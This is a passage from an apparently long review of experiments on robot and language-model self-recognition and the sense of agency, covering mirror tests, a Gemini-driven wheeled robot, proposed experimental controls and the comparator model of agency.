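5. Therefore I did not take a silencing pill (from 3 and 4).

The researchers gave the robots the first two lines in advance, as formulas, and a theorem-proving program derived the last two. Only line 3 depends on the robot detecting a sound it made itself. That line contains two facts, that somebody said "I don't know" and that the speaker was this robot. To establish the second, the robot must distinguish its own voice from others.

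Bringsjord and colleagues also ran the test in a simulated world, where they gave the robot line 3 ready-made once its message had appeared on the screen. They explain that this formula stands in for a perceptual process they did not model, in which a robot might combine the sound with the feeling of its own voice box vibrating. They report that the real Nao could hear itself and updated its knowledge, but they don't explain how it recognised the voice as its own.

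This is harder than it sounds, because all three robots are the same model and try to say the same words, presumably at about the same moment. A muted Nao therefore sends a command to speak and then hears the expected words in the expected voice, on schedule. A time window like Stoytchev's would label the sound "self", and the muted robot would go on to prove, by perfectly valid logic, that nobody had muted it. To avoid this mistake, it needs a cue that separates its own loudspeaker from its neighbour's, such as loudness at the microphones in its head. (It could also look up its own volume setting, which would solve the puzzle without any hearing at all.)

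Researchers at Utrecht University called the news coverage a gross exaggeration in *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2015). They argued that the robots need only some well-known patterns of reasoning and enough self-observation to remember what they said. This is slightly too simple. A robot also has to know that the sound came out, since the muted robots could remember trying to speak too.

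Bringsjord would not dispute the main criticism. The paper begins with a disclaimer that he does not believe the robots are self-conscious, because he thinks no machine can have subjective experience. He aims to build machines that pass well-defined tests of the structure of self-consciousness. In an email to The Christian Science Monitor for *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, he listed this test's requirements, including a proof and a counterpart of the word "I". The Naos' software has both, but in the simulation the researchers wrote the "I" into line 3.

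### Talking through a mirror image

The same laboratory had earlier programmed a simulated robot, Cogito, to pass a mirror test by logic. One rule states that an agent that twice performs the same action as Cogito at the same moment is Cogito's reflection. Other rules state that a red mark on the reflection means a red mark on Cogito, that Cogito does not want a mark, and that wiping its forehead will remove one. Cogito infers from these rules that it should wipe its forehead.

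Cogito's program has a statement for nearly every step in Hoffmann and colleagues' model of the mark test, including the motive that their Nao lacked. But the programmers wrote all of these statements, and the rule about matching actions can easily give a false result. If someone waved left and then right in time with Cogito, the program would identify that person as its reflection.

In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) describe a robot that turns its sensor signals into symbols, talks to itself about them, and infers whether the robot in the mirror is itself. They present this as an alternative to methods that compare the movement a robot senses in its own body with the movement it sees, and draw on psychological research that links inner speech with self-reflection in people.

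Chella, Pipitone and colleagues had designed the software architecture for this inner voice from psychologists' models, in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020). The robot's conclusion therefore depends on a designed dialogue and on the information already in the symbols. If the software compares the robot's movements with the reflection's before producing the symbols, the robot has already identified itself when it speaks, and the speech only reports the result. The speech helps the robot identify itself if the comparison takes place in the dialogue instead.

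Repeating the mirror test with the inner speech switched off would help to show which is the case. Pipitone and Chella made a similar comparison in *What robots want?* (2021), where a robot cooperated with human partners with and without inner speech, but that study didn't test mirror self-recognition. Inner speech can't be necessary for passing a mark test, since chimpanzees pass without language. Pipitone and Chella claim only that it can provide a robust way for a robot to recognise itself.

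### A language model asked what it is

A large language model can already produce fluent sentences about itself, so it needs no specially written dialogue. In *Sensorimotor features of self-awareness in multimodal large language models*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the sensors of a wheeled robot and asked the model what it was.

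The robot, a Mecabot Pro, weighs 10.8 kg and can roll in any direction. Gemini received readings from four sources:

- wheel sensors, which give position, orientation and speed (together called odometry);
- a sensor for acceleration;
- a laser scanner, reduced to the distance of the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions;
- a colour camera.

It also received a summary of its previous answers, which served as its memory. From these inputs it had to estimate its dimensions, how it was moving, what kind of entity it was, and what its surroundings looked like. It did this 657 times during three and a half minutes of driving.

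A separate copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every answer from 0 to 5, using written criteria and the correct facts about the robot. The answers about what kind of entity it was improved most clearly. The copy being tested first called itself a "static sensing unit", which scored 0, but the scores soon settled around 4. A later answer described a mobile indoor robot that avoids obstacles, though no answer identified the exact model of robot.

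The researchers then removed one input at a time. These are the average scores:

| Input removed | Dimensions | Movement | Entity | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 2.59 |
| Memory | 3.61 | 2.86 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Camera | 3.59 | 3.04 | 1.66 | not scored |
| Odometry | 3.98 | 3.19 | 3.78 | 2.56 |
| Acceleration | 3.99 | 2.93 | 3.59 | 2.56 |
| Laser scanner | 3.96 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 2.64 |

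Without the camera, Gemini routinely described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. Without memory, its scores jumped between 0 and 5 from one answer to the next.

In a revised version, retitled *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues claim that the system reaches "the foundational stages associated with the minimal self". They argue that it clearly meets the first two of Rochat's levels, differentiation and situation, and partly meets the third, identification. They also call self-recognition necessary for the minimal self, which they define by body ownership and a sense of agency.

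### Which answers depended on the sensors

The researchers base their case on how the answers changed. They kept robotics terms out of the instructions, calling the sensors "sources of information", for example. They also included a sample answer about a flying blue whale to see whether Gemini would copy it. When they removed the camera, Gemini's answer changed to a drone, which is a sensible guess without a view of the floor. Removing the camera should have made little difference if Gemini had only been repeating the instructions, or a habit from its training text of calling itself a machine. Gemini's general knowledge about robots came from training, but it needed the sensor data to decide which part of that knowledge applied.

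This is good evidence that the entity answers depended on the camera and the memory. The evidence is weaker for the other sensors, since the entity score rose when the researchers removed odometry or acceleration. They say the full system did better than every reduced version, but in their table this is true only for movement.

The dimension scores are the least convincing, because they rose whichever input the researchers removed. With every input available, Gemini's average estimates were wrong by 41% to 56%, yet they scored 3.14. The instructions and scoring criteria, which Dellibarda Varela (2025), in *Embodied Artificial Cognition*, prints in full, help to explain this. A score of 3 requires little more than three numbers in metres that could describe a physical object. The blue whale in the sample answer was also robot-sized, at 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 metres:

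| | Height | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.226 m | 0.541 m | 0.581 m |
| Gemini's average estimate | 0.34 m | 0.24 m | 0.34 m |
| Sample answer | 0.30 m | 0.40 m | 0.45 m |

Gemini would have been closer on all three measurements if it had copied the whale.

The instructions also supplied part of the distinction between self and other. They stated that Gemini had a physical structure with a camera on top, and that "the individuals or objects you see in the photo are not you". They did not allow the answer "unknown", so Gemini had to name some kind of entity however little evidence it had. Each test removed only one input, so none shows what Gemini would have answered from the instructions alone. Its first answer, "static sensing unit", already describes a machine, so the later data may mainly have added that the machine was moving.

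An answer can depend entirely on the sensors without being about the self. An engineer given the same readings and pictures from an unknown device could work out that they came from a small wheeled robot. A useful control would give Gemini the same data and ask what kind of device had recorded it. If the answers were just as good, the task would measure the ability to identify a device, and the "I" in the original answers would come from the wording of the question.

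None of the answers required evidence that the robot had caused a change. A separate navigation program drove the robot, so Gemini sent no motor commands and received no copy of any. It therefore could not compare a command with its result, something even Nico's first program did. Dellibarda Varela describes other runs in which a person steered the robot by remote control. The scores were highly consistent with those from autonomous driving, which he takes as a sign that the findings are robust. But this also means that the scores hardly depended on who was causing the movement, which a test of agency has to detect. The movement criteria include "navigating autonomously" in an example of a top answer, which would be false under remote control.

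The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how the four kinds of score influence one another. They conclude that the system must recognise what it is before it can interpret its own movement. This may describe how Gemini's answers relate to one another, since a system that identifies itself as a drone will report hovering. But the model tests how well one proposed pattern of causes fits the data, and other patterns might fit equally well. The 657 answers also aren't independent, because each one draws on a summary of those before it.

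The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about a minimal self. Gemini can combine sensor readings, pictures and memory into a plausible description of the machine that carries the sensors. That could be useful to a robot, but it tests neither agency nor the ability to pick out its own body from others, which vision-language models given a robot's joint angles did poorly. (Whether any report, however accurate, could reveal experience is a further question.)

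### When the instructions contradict the mirror

Two simulation studies from 2026 varied the instructions as well as the sensory evidence. *MirrorBench* had 18 models steer a hand to a mark on their simulated body, which they could see only in a mirror. When the prompt mentioned the mirror and set out how to reason about it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the mark in 50% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44%. When the prompt left out the mirror, none of the 18 models ever reached the mark, although the scene was the same. People using the same controls always succeeded. The models' successes evidently depended on what the prompt told them.

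Ziliotto and colleagues had models find the cube that matched their own body's colour in a room with a mirror. With no other agents in the room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90% of runs. When the researchers left the mirror in place but gave the model a false sentence about its colour, this fell to 14%, even though the mirror came into its view in every run. The model named its true colour at some point in only 29% of these runs, compared with 100% before. Its statements about its own body apparently followed the text more than the reflection. Newer models may resist a false sentence better, but the same check would work on them.

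With the mirror removed, the models had no evidence of their body's colour and in this condition could answer "unknown", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a colour in every run and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%. Naming the right colour also did not guarantee choosing the right cube. Given the false sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 95% of runs but went to the matching cube in only 33%.

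## Ruling out easier explanations of a pass

Ziliotto and colleagues gave a model a false sentence about its own colour, changing one possible source of the right answer without changing the others. Judging whether a robot has shown that it can tell itself from others requires several controls of this kind, because a robot can pick out its own body for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

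| Easier explanation | Control | What each outcome means |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises what it looks like. | Add an identical twin that moves independently. In other trials, change the robot's covers or colours. | If it picks the twin about half the time, or fails in new covers, it relies on appearance. If it passes both, it is using something else. |
| It knows where its body usually appears. | Swap the bodies' places, and move the camera or mirror. | If its choice stays with the old place, it relies on position. If its choice follows its body, it doesn't. |
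| It accepts any regular movement of a familiar kind. | Show a replay of its own earlier movements, and live video with a delay. | If it calls these "self", rhythm or style is enough. If it accepts only undelayed live video, the movement has to match what it is doing now. |
| It accepts anything it can predict. | Put a still object and a pendulum in view. | If it calls either one "self", a low prediction error is enough. If it rejects both, it also needs a link to its joints or commands. |
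| One of the options is always the robot. | Hide the robot in some trials and allow the answer "none". | If it still picks a body, it can only rank the options. If it answers "none", it can also reject them all. |
| It learned the answer during the test. | Stop all learning before the test. Separately, let it retrain on something that isn't its body. | If it passes without learning, it had the ability beforehand. If it needs retraining, and then accepts the other thing too, it learns to claim whatever it can predict. |
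| It accepts whatever it controls. | Give it a cursor or a remote arm. | If it calls this "self", it has found what it controls. If it rejects this and still accepts its own arm, it has found its body. |

If a robot is shown a recording of itself made a minute ago, "other" is the correct answer when the question is whether the robot is causing the movement now, but the wrong answer when the question is whose body it is. Children also don't find the two questions equally hard. According to *Chimpanzees recognize their own delayed self-image*, they recognise themselves in delayed video only about two years after they can do so in a mirror.

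### Holding everything else constant

Bahrick and Watson took care to make their two films of infants' legs differ in only one respect. Earlier studies had shown babies their faces, which added a cue, because a face in a mirror always looks back and a recorded face often doesn't. Filming only the legs removed that cue. They also recorded each infant's live picture and used it as the "other baby" for the next infant, so neither kind of film contained more kicking overall. The observer who timed the infants' looking didn't know which screen was which.

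An experimenter testing a robot can do the same by using the recording from one session as the distractor in the next. This keeps the lighting, body and amount of movement constant.

The third infant experiment was the replay control, in which each baby saw a live picture of itself beside a recording of itself. Eighteen of the 20 infants looked longer at the recording. However, they had already sat through four minutes of filming, so by the time of the test they might have been kicking less or have grown bored with live pictures. With a robot, the experimenter can program the same amount of movement for the recording and the test.

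But if a robot sends a command exactly every five seconds, a replay that starts in time with a command will match the timing of every new movement, and a program that uses only timing will accept it. Sending commands at random intervals prevents this.

The twin and the new covers test different things. A robot that passes with a twin can't be relying on appearance alone, but it may still need its usual outline. For example, Chen and colleagues' network matches joint angles to silhouettes, so a long coat would presumably confuse it even though a twin did not.

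For position, a good example is Stoytchev's *Toward Video-Guided Robot Behaviors*. His robot had to use a live television picture of its arm to reach for an object it couldn't see directly. He digitally erased the half of the camera image that showed the real arm, so the robot could not find its arm on the screen by comparing the two pictures. The bib that hid the infants' legs served the same purpose. He also rotated the television picture by 50 degrees in some trials and enlarged it 1.6 times in others. The robot worked out the shift, rotation and scale correctly in all 30 trials.

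The robot then grasped the object in all five attempts with the normal picture, four of five with the rotated one and none of five with the enlarged one. Stoytchev blames the failures on poor colour tracking. If he is right, someone who saw only the grasping scores would wrongly conclude that the robot couldn't cope with an enlarged image of itself.

### Delays, and what a failure means

Delayed live video changes only the timing of what the robot sees, leaving its body and movements the same. A range of delays works better than a single long one, which can show only that timing has some effect on the robot's response. *Manual Dexterity Is a Strong Predictor of Visuo-Motor Temporal Integration in Children* describes a suitable design, in which children watched their own hand at 18 different delays, from 33 to 600 milliseconds, in random order, and went through the set four times.

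The artificial delay at which a robot stops answering "self" shows how quickly a mimic would have to respond to fool it. A program that checks only posture will still answer "self" at a long delay if the robot moves slowly, and at any delay if it keeps still. The robot should not be learning during these trials, because a program that re-estimates its own delay could adopt the artificial one, much as Stoytchev's program did when a mimic was in view from the start.

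How much delay people tolerate depends on the task. In the rubber hand illusion, people see someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling strokes on their own hidden hand, and many begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement* notes that the illusion breaks if the strokes are more than about 300 milliseconds apart. Three-year-olds who recognise themselves in a mirror fail to recognise their own actions in video delayed by two seconds, according to *Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus) recognize their own past actions*.

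Results with younger infants are less stable than the 1985 experiments might suggest. Zmyj's *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited* describes two studies of six-month-olds watching their own legs live and with a delay. In one, the infants had no overall preference for the delayed picture. In the other, they were tested twice and preferred it both times, but the strength of an infant's preference in the first test did not predict its preference in the second. A similar problem could easily go unnoticed in robotics, where a laboratory may have one robot and one trained network. Retraining the network from new random starting values and testing it on another day would show whether the result comes from the method or from one lucky run.

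A failure can also have causes unrelated to the self. Suddendorf's *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality* started from the finding that three-year-olds often miss a sticker on their own head when they watch a film made three minutes earlier. In the original study, by Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux, none of the two-year-olds reached for the sticker, compared with 25% of three-year-olds and 75% of four-year-olds. The researchers thought the older children had acquired a sense of self that extends through time.

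Suddendorf repeated the test with 40 three- and four-year-olds and added a task in which the surprise was an object in the room that the children could see only on the film. The results followed the same pattern. Children who failed with the film could find the sticker with a mirror, and those who found the sticker on film also tended to find the object. The children who failed therefore seem to have trouble applying surprising information from a film to the present, whether or not it is about themselves. A robot that fails with delayed or mirrored video should also be tested on finding an object, such as a ball, that it can see only in that video. If it fails that test too, its first failure is weak evidence about whether it can recognize itself.

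### Hiding the robot and stopping it from learning

A program that always answers "self" is right whenever the robot is in view. Evaluating a pass therefore requires knowing both how often the robot identifies itself when it is in view and how often it mistakes something else for itself when it is not. The 2026 humanoid study did not measure the second rate, because one of the two bodies was always the robot. A program that had to choose a body in every trial and scored 99% with the robot present would score 49.5% if the robot were absent from half the trials, because every choice in those trials would be wrong.

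A robot can fairly learn during a test. Lanillos and colleagues compare TIAGo's retraining with the time primates need at a mirror before they recognise themselves. But a robot that has to retrain first might learn to predict other things just as well as its reflection.

To find out, the experimenter could draw a dot on a screen, move it according to TIAGo's joint angles, and retrain the robot on the dot's movement. TIAGo would probably label the dot "self", since the dot would be at least as predictable as the robot's hand.

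### A cursor that obeys the robot

The dot is also the simplest test of whether a robot finds its body or just anything it controls. Suppose the dot moves after every command the robot sends and at no other time. Both of Stoytchev's indices would then be close to 1, and knowing the command would make it much easier to predict where the dot goes. A method that equates the self with what the robot controls ought to classify the dot as part of the self.

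A robot might reject a dot that it controls simply because the dot responds too quickly. Stoytchev's program accepted only movements that began roughly a second after a command, so it would reject a dot that responded within a tenth of a second. The experimenter might then conclude that the robot could tell its body from a cursor, when it had only detected a difference in delay. To rule this out, the experimenter has to make the dot respond as slowly as the arm.

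People might also treat a cursor as "self". *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, by Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, describes an experiment in which people controlled the size of a virtual balloon and the size and colour of a virtual square. They felt some ownership of the shapes when the changes consistently matched their actions. But control or timing doesn't always override appearance. *Body Perception in Newborns* describes ten-month-olds whose preferences showed they could tell whether touches they felt matched touches they saw on a doll's legs. They showed no such preference when the touches were on wooden blocks.

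A robot can reasonably label a cursor "self" if the label means "I am causing this", but the label is wrong if it means "this is my body". Stoytchev's program deliberately extends the robot's representation of its body to an image on a screen, and he names moving a cursor as a possible next use.

A remote arm is a harder test than a dot because it can look exactly like the robot's own. If the remote arm follows the robot's commands, pushing the real arm will distinguish the two, as it would with a copy wired to TIAGo's commands, because only the real arm will move. If the remote arm copies the joint readings instead, both will move, so the experimenter needs another method. Stroking each arm works if the robot has touch sensors. Blocking each arm in turn also works, because only blocking the real arm stops the robot's joint readings from changing.

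### Crossing active with passive movement

Georgie and colleagues reviewed how psychologists measure the minimal self and asked which measures would work on robots. Questionnaires wouldn't, so they looked at behaviour. One behavioural measure is *intentional binding*, in which people judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than an involuntary movement and the same effect. This was thought to reflect prediction, but some studies suggest that merely controlling when something happens is enough to produce it.

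In the rubber hand illusion, people misjudge their real hand as lying closer to the rubber one, an error called *proprioceptive drift*. Hinz and colleagues reproduced a drift in a robot arm. However, their human participants' drift did not correlate with how strongly they felt the illusion, so drift in a robot is weak evidence of anything like ownership. The usual illusion can't test agency, because the participant has to keep still. Georgie and colleagues recommend giving robots an "active" version, in which the participant moves.

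Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, had already done this with people. Each participant put their right hand in a box with a gloved wooden hand on top. A thin rod joined the two index fingers, so when the participant tapped, the wooden finger tapped too. In passive trials, the participant relaxed while a hidden experimenter moved both fingers in similar taps. In half the conditions, the experimenters also turned the wooden hand 180 degrees.

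The 32 participants rated statements about ownership and agency from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). The last column lists the answers a robot should give in the equivalent test.

| Who moves the finger | Visible hand | Ownership | Agency | Correct answers for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Normal position | 2.12 | 2.52 | My body; I moved it |
| Participant | Turned round | −0.62 | 2.20 | Not my body; I moved it |
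| Experimenter | Normal position | 1.57 | −0.61 | My body; I didn't move it |
| Experimenter | Turned round | −0.91 | −1.50 | Not my body; I didn't move it |

Turning the hand round removed ownership and left agency nearly intact, while passive movement did the reverse. If both ratings reflected a single feeling, they should have risen and fallen together. In an earlier experiment, a delay of about half a second lowered ownership to −0.99 and agency to 0.66. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports the same separation in a later experiment that combined all three changes.

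The drift in hand position supported the ownership ratings. With the hand in its normal position, drift was 0.77 cm for active movement and 0.60 cm for passive movement, and there was no drift towards the hand when it was turned round. Unlike Hinz and colleagues, Kalckert and Ehrsson also found that people with more drift reported more ownership, although that comparison had only 17 participants.

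People in the normal position were mistaken, of course, since the hand was made of wood. A test of whether a robot is right should use its real arm there, and a remote arm for the other position:

1. In active trials, the robot sends random commands and the experimenter records the movements.
2. In passive trials, the robot's motors are slack and another machine pushes its arm through the same recorded movements.
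3. In half of each, the camera shows the real arm. In the other half, it shows a remote arm that copies the joint angles but faces the other way.
4. Some trials of every kind have a half-second delay in the picture.
5. The robot answers two questions each time: whether this is its body, and whether it is causing the movement.

The motors need to be slack because a motor commanded to hold its position will push back when something moves the arm, so the robot would be sending commands in what was meant to be a passive trial. Kalckert and Ehrsson had the same worry and used the rod to check that participants were neither helping nor resisting.

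A robot with only one label, "self", can't produce the pattern in the table. A program that matches posture to a picture could correctly label the body as its own in both active and passive trials, but would have to guess who was moving it. One that relies on the timing of its commands could detect whether it caused the movement, but would label the remote arm as its body.

### How much a perfect score proves

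Robot studies often report no errors at all, which sounds conclusive. But a robot that is wrong 3% of the time still has a fair chance of getting through a short test without a mistake. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

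| Independent trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With a 3% error rate, the chance of a perfect score on 100 trials is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a much higher error rate would make a perfect score unlikely. For a perfect score on a larger test of *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. One error in 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7%.

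TIAGo recognised its reflection in all 100 trials, but these were ten runs at each of ten positions. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3%. If the position decided the result, so that all ten runs there had to succeed or fail together, there were effectively only ten trials and the bound is 26%. The right figure is probably between the two. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per position and ρ is how closely runs at one position resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 trials count as about 18 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 15%. Nobody can estimate ρ from TIAGo's results, because there were no failures to show whether failures cluster by position.

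Nico's 20 repetitions give a bound of 14%. They are more independent than TIAGo's in one respect, because Nico's builders reset what it had learned each time. However, the bound applies only to further trials with the same robot and the same person.

Even a small test can rule out guessing. A robot that guesses between "self" and "other" would get all ten trials right in only about one in a thousand ten-trial tests. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the robot is doing something other than guessing, though it is poor evidence that the robot would succeed reliably.

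Video quickly yields many test pictures, but neighbouring frames are not independent trials. At 30 frames a second, an arm that holds a pose for two seconds produces 60 nearly identical pictures, and a program that gets one wrong will probably get them all wrong. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by frame and reported 99.69% with a person in view. At that rate, 31 of every 10,000 frames would be wrong, which could reflect 31 separate mistakes or one mistake lasting about a second.

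Neighbouring frames can also inflate the score. If some frames from a recording are used for training and the ones in between for testing, the program has already trained on near-copies of almost every test picture. Keeping whole recordings out of training avoids this. Counting errors by recording, or at least by separate movement, gives a more realistic value for *n*.

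## Whether a correct prediction amounts to a sense of agency

Suppose a robot passes all of those controls. Its predictions match what it senses when it causes a movement and fail when something else does, and it labels the movement "self" or "other" accordingly. By the roboticist's definition, it has a sense of agency. It is harder to say whether it has anything like a person's sense of agency. That depends on whether people get theirs from such a match, as the comparator model holds, and on whether the match is enough by itself.

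### What the comparator explains in people

The model is influential largely because it has been used to explain a symptom of schizophrenia. People with *delusions of control* feel that someone or something else is moving their body, although they can pick up a cup as well as anybody. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation in 2000, which Christensen and Grünbaum recount in *Sense of agency for movements* (2018). According to this explanation, the patients' motor systems make accurate predictions, so their movements look normal, but the predictions don't reach awareness, and the patients are therefore not aware of having started the movement.

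*The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) collects the evidence for this kind of account. In a 1989 experiment, people moved a joystick left or right to fire at a target, but the rule linking the joystick to the targets kept changing, so they made mistakes. The bullet stayed out of sight for its first two seconds. Patients with delusions of control made no more errors than other people, but they were less likely to correct an error before the bullet appeared. To correct an error that early, people must know which way they just moved without seeing the result, and a prediction could give them that knowledge.

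The best-known evidence is that people can't tickle themselves, which is a case of sensory attenuation. *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1998) used a device that stroked a person's left palm while either the person's own right hand or an experimenter worked it. People find the touch less ticklish when they produce it themselves. Brain scans in *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) showed that the area of cortex that registers touch is also less active when the touch is self-produced.

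Moving one hand can't by itself explain why a person's own touch feels duller on the other. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) kept the movement but varied how closely the touch matched the prediction. People moved one robot with their left hand, and a second robot stroked their right palm. According to Carruthers, when the second robot lagged 0.3 seconds behind the first, people's own touch felt as intense as somebody else's. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000), a review, reports that the dulling shrinks as the gap between prediction and feedback grows.

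Patients with delusions of control, or with related symptoms such as hearing voices, felt no difference between drawing a piece of foam across their own palm and having an experimenter do it. Carruthers calls such results only suggestive, because many of these studies group several symptoms together.

Two experiments by Sato and Yasuda (2005) come closest to testing agency itself. In one, people learned that each of two buttons produced its own tone, then rated from 0 to 100 whether they had produced the tone they heard. They answered 100 for the expected tone and less when the tone was late or wrong. In the other, a computer sometimes played the tone, timed to each person's average reaction time. When people pressed the button at about that moment, they tended to claim the tone as their own. A match can therefore lead people to claim an event they didn't cause.

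### Cases that should refute it

Carruthers values the model partly because it is falsifiable. Finding someone who had a sense of agency without feedback, without a prediction, or without comparing the two would refute it. So would finding someone whose comparator worked but who had no sense of agency.

Two patients, I.W. and G.L., seemed to fit the first case because they felt in control of their bodies despite having lost touch and the sense of where their limbs are. But they normally watch what they do, so they have visual feedback. When I.W. told a story with his hands hidden behind a screen, he made 14 recognisable gestures in 20 seconds before announcing that he was starting to use his hands. G.L. saw a video of herself gesturing and said she had not felt in control of those movements at the time. Both reports match what the comparator model would predict, though they concern only gestures,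 which may work differently from reaching.

Healthy people can also be wrong about their movements without losing the sense of agency. Participants in another experiment drew a straight line with a hidden mouse while the computer bent the line on the screen. They corrected for a bend of 5 or 10 degrees without noticing it, and reported a bend only when it reached 15 degrees. Some critics conclude that feedback can't matter much for agency. Carruthers replies that the brain must represent the feedback for the comparison to work, but the person doesn't have to be aware of it, and that the participants' successful corrections show their brains did represent it.

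Carruthers's other replies are more strained. Some amputees feel that they can move a missing arm, and he has to suppose that the brain produces false feedback from it. In the "helping hands" experiment, people stood with their arms at their sides while somebody behind them reached forward, so that the helper's arms looked like their own. They felt more control over those arms if they heard each instruction to the helper beforehand. Carruthers suggests that the brain mistook the instruction for a prediction. This is possible, but if almost anything can serve as a prediction or as feedback, the model is harder to refute than he says. He admits that it needs adjusting case by case.

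### What a match leaves out

Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, raise an objection that would stand even if every one of those cases went the comparator's way. They ask what a match can represent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sense of agency is the feeling that my action caused an event in the outside world.
2. An agent with that feeling must represent the content "my action *a* caused event *e*".
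3. This content has at least two parts, that the action is mine, or mine(*a*), and that it caused the event, or cause(*a*, *e*).
4. A match represents at most that two signals are the same, or equal(prediction, observation).
5. Neither mine(*a*) nor cause(*a*, *e*) follows from that equality alone.
6. So an agent that detects a match needs some further process before it can have a sense of agency.

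The fourth line includes "at most" because a comparator may just sort signals into two bins without representing even the equality. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues borrow a comparison from psychologist Jean Mandler, who pointed out that a factory machine can separate nuts from bolts without having a concept of either.

They accept that adults feel agency when prediction and feedback match, but argue that adults already have whatever else the feeling requires. Psychologists testing adults can therefore ignore those other requirements, but robot builders can't, because a robot has only what its builders put in or what it has learned.

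Their example is the robot that Schillaci and colleagues taught to predict the noise of its own motors. It removed the noise better when it was the one moving. How, they ask, does it know that it made the noise? They see three possibilities:

- It doesn't know. It sorts sounds by how well they fit its prediction, and the researchers call the two groups "self" and "other".
- The researchers wrote the labels into the program, so the bins have names, but the robot still only sorts.
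- The robot infers from the match that its own earlier action produced the sound, and that it is a separate thing in the world.

Only the last could give the robot a sense of agency, and that sense would come from the inference. To make this inference, they say, a robot needs a model of itself and of its environment, and the ability to reason about causes. It also has to turn the match and the change it observed into a form it can reason about.

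A defender of the comparator can answer part of this. The forward model receives a copy of only the robot's own commands, so the robot hardly needs a separate symbol to mark the action as its own. But that doesn't establish what caused the event that followed. When Sato and Yasuda's computer played the tone, the prediction matched just as it would have if the button had worked. People wrongly concluded "I did that", which is a claim about a cause, and the match is the same whether that claim is true or false.

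The second premise is the most open to doubt because it assumes that a feeling of agency must have this causal content. Someone could reject it by arguing that the feeling is simpler, a kind of ease when things go as expected. They would then have to explain why that ease feels like *doing* something, since a familiar tune on the radio also goes as expected and listeners don't feel that they are playing it.

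### Moving a finger and ringing a bell

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues are concerned with events in the outside world. Christensen and Grünbaum complain that researchers keep conflating these with movements. They call the sense that I am lifting my finger *narrow* agency, and the sense that I am ringing the doorbell *broad* agency. The same finger press can ring a bell in one place and switch on a light in another, so a copy of the motor command isn't enough to predict which will happen. Predicting the ring requires knowledge of the bell, including how long it takes to sound. A system that predicts how a moving finger will feel may lack access to this knowledge.

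So the comparator is more plausible for narrow agency, but they argue that a simpler theory explains it equally well. In their *motor-signal model*, the command or its copy produces the feeling of agency directly, and the comparison matters at most when something goes wrong. If a machine moved a person's finger just as the person had predicted, the comparator model implies that the person should feel they had moved it, while the motor-signal model implies that they should feel this only if they had sent the command.

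Christensen and Grünbaum tried to produce that illusion with a mechanical hand that could lift people's fingers. In the first experiment, nine people had to raise an index finger when a green light came on and keep it still for a yellow one. Each person saw 400 lights, about 80% of them green, and on half of the trials the machine lifted the finger at about the time the person would have. Muscle recordings showed whether the person had moved the finger themselves. In only 11 of roughly 720 yellow-light trials did people claim to have moved when they hadn't, and more of those were trials in which the machine hadn't lifted the finger.

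In the second experiment, 14 people prepared to lift one finger and sometimes had to switch to another at the last moment, while the machine lifted the finger they had first prepared to lift. They almost never claimed the machine's movement as their own.

Christensen and Grünbaum say that these results favour the motor-signal model, though they acknowledge that a failure to find an illusion proves little. The support may be even weaker than they suggest, because somebody who correctly held still for a yellow light may have sent no command and so made no prediction. In that case, the comparator model wouldn't predict an illusion either. A small mismatch in timing might also have prevented an illusion in the second experiment, because the machine always moved 250 milliseconds after the signal, whereas people's reaction times vary.

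They also object to using tickling as evidence. A better match makes a touch feel *weaker*, but it is supposed to make the sense of agency *stronger*, so something would have to invert the signal. This seems a minor difficulty, since TIAGo's program uses a minus sign to turn a small error into a high probability of "self". The more serious worry is that dulling a touch and feeling responsible for it may be separate effects of the same prediction.

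Under the motor-signal model, narrow agency is almost trivial for a robot, because any robot that records its commands can tell when it has tried to move. Most of the robot experiments test something closer to broad agency. TIAGo, for example, had to learn where its hand would appear in a mirror, because that depends on the mirror's position, which no motor command contains.

### A feeling or a judgement

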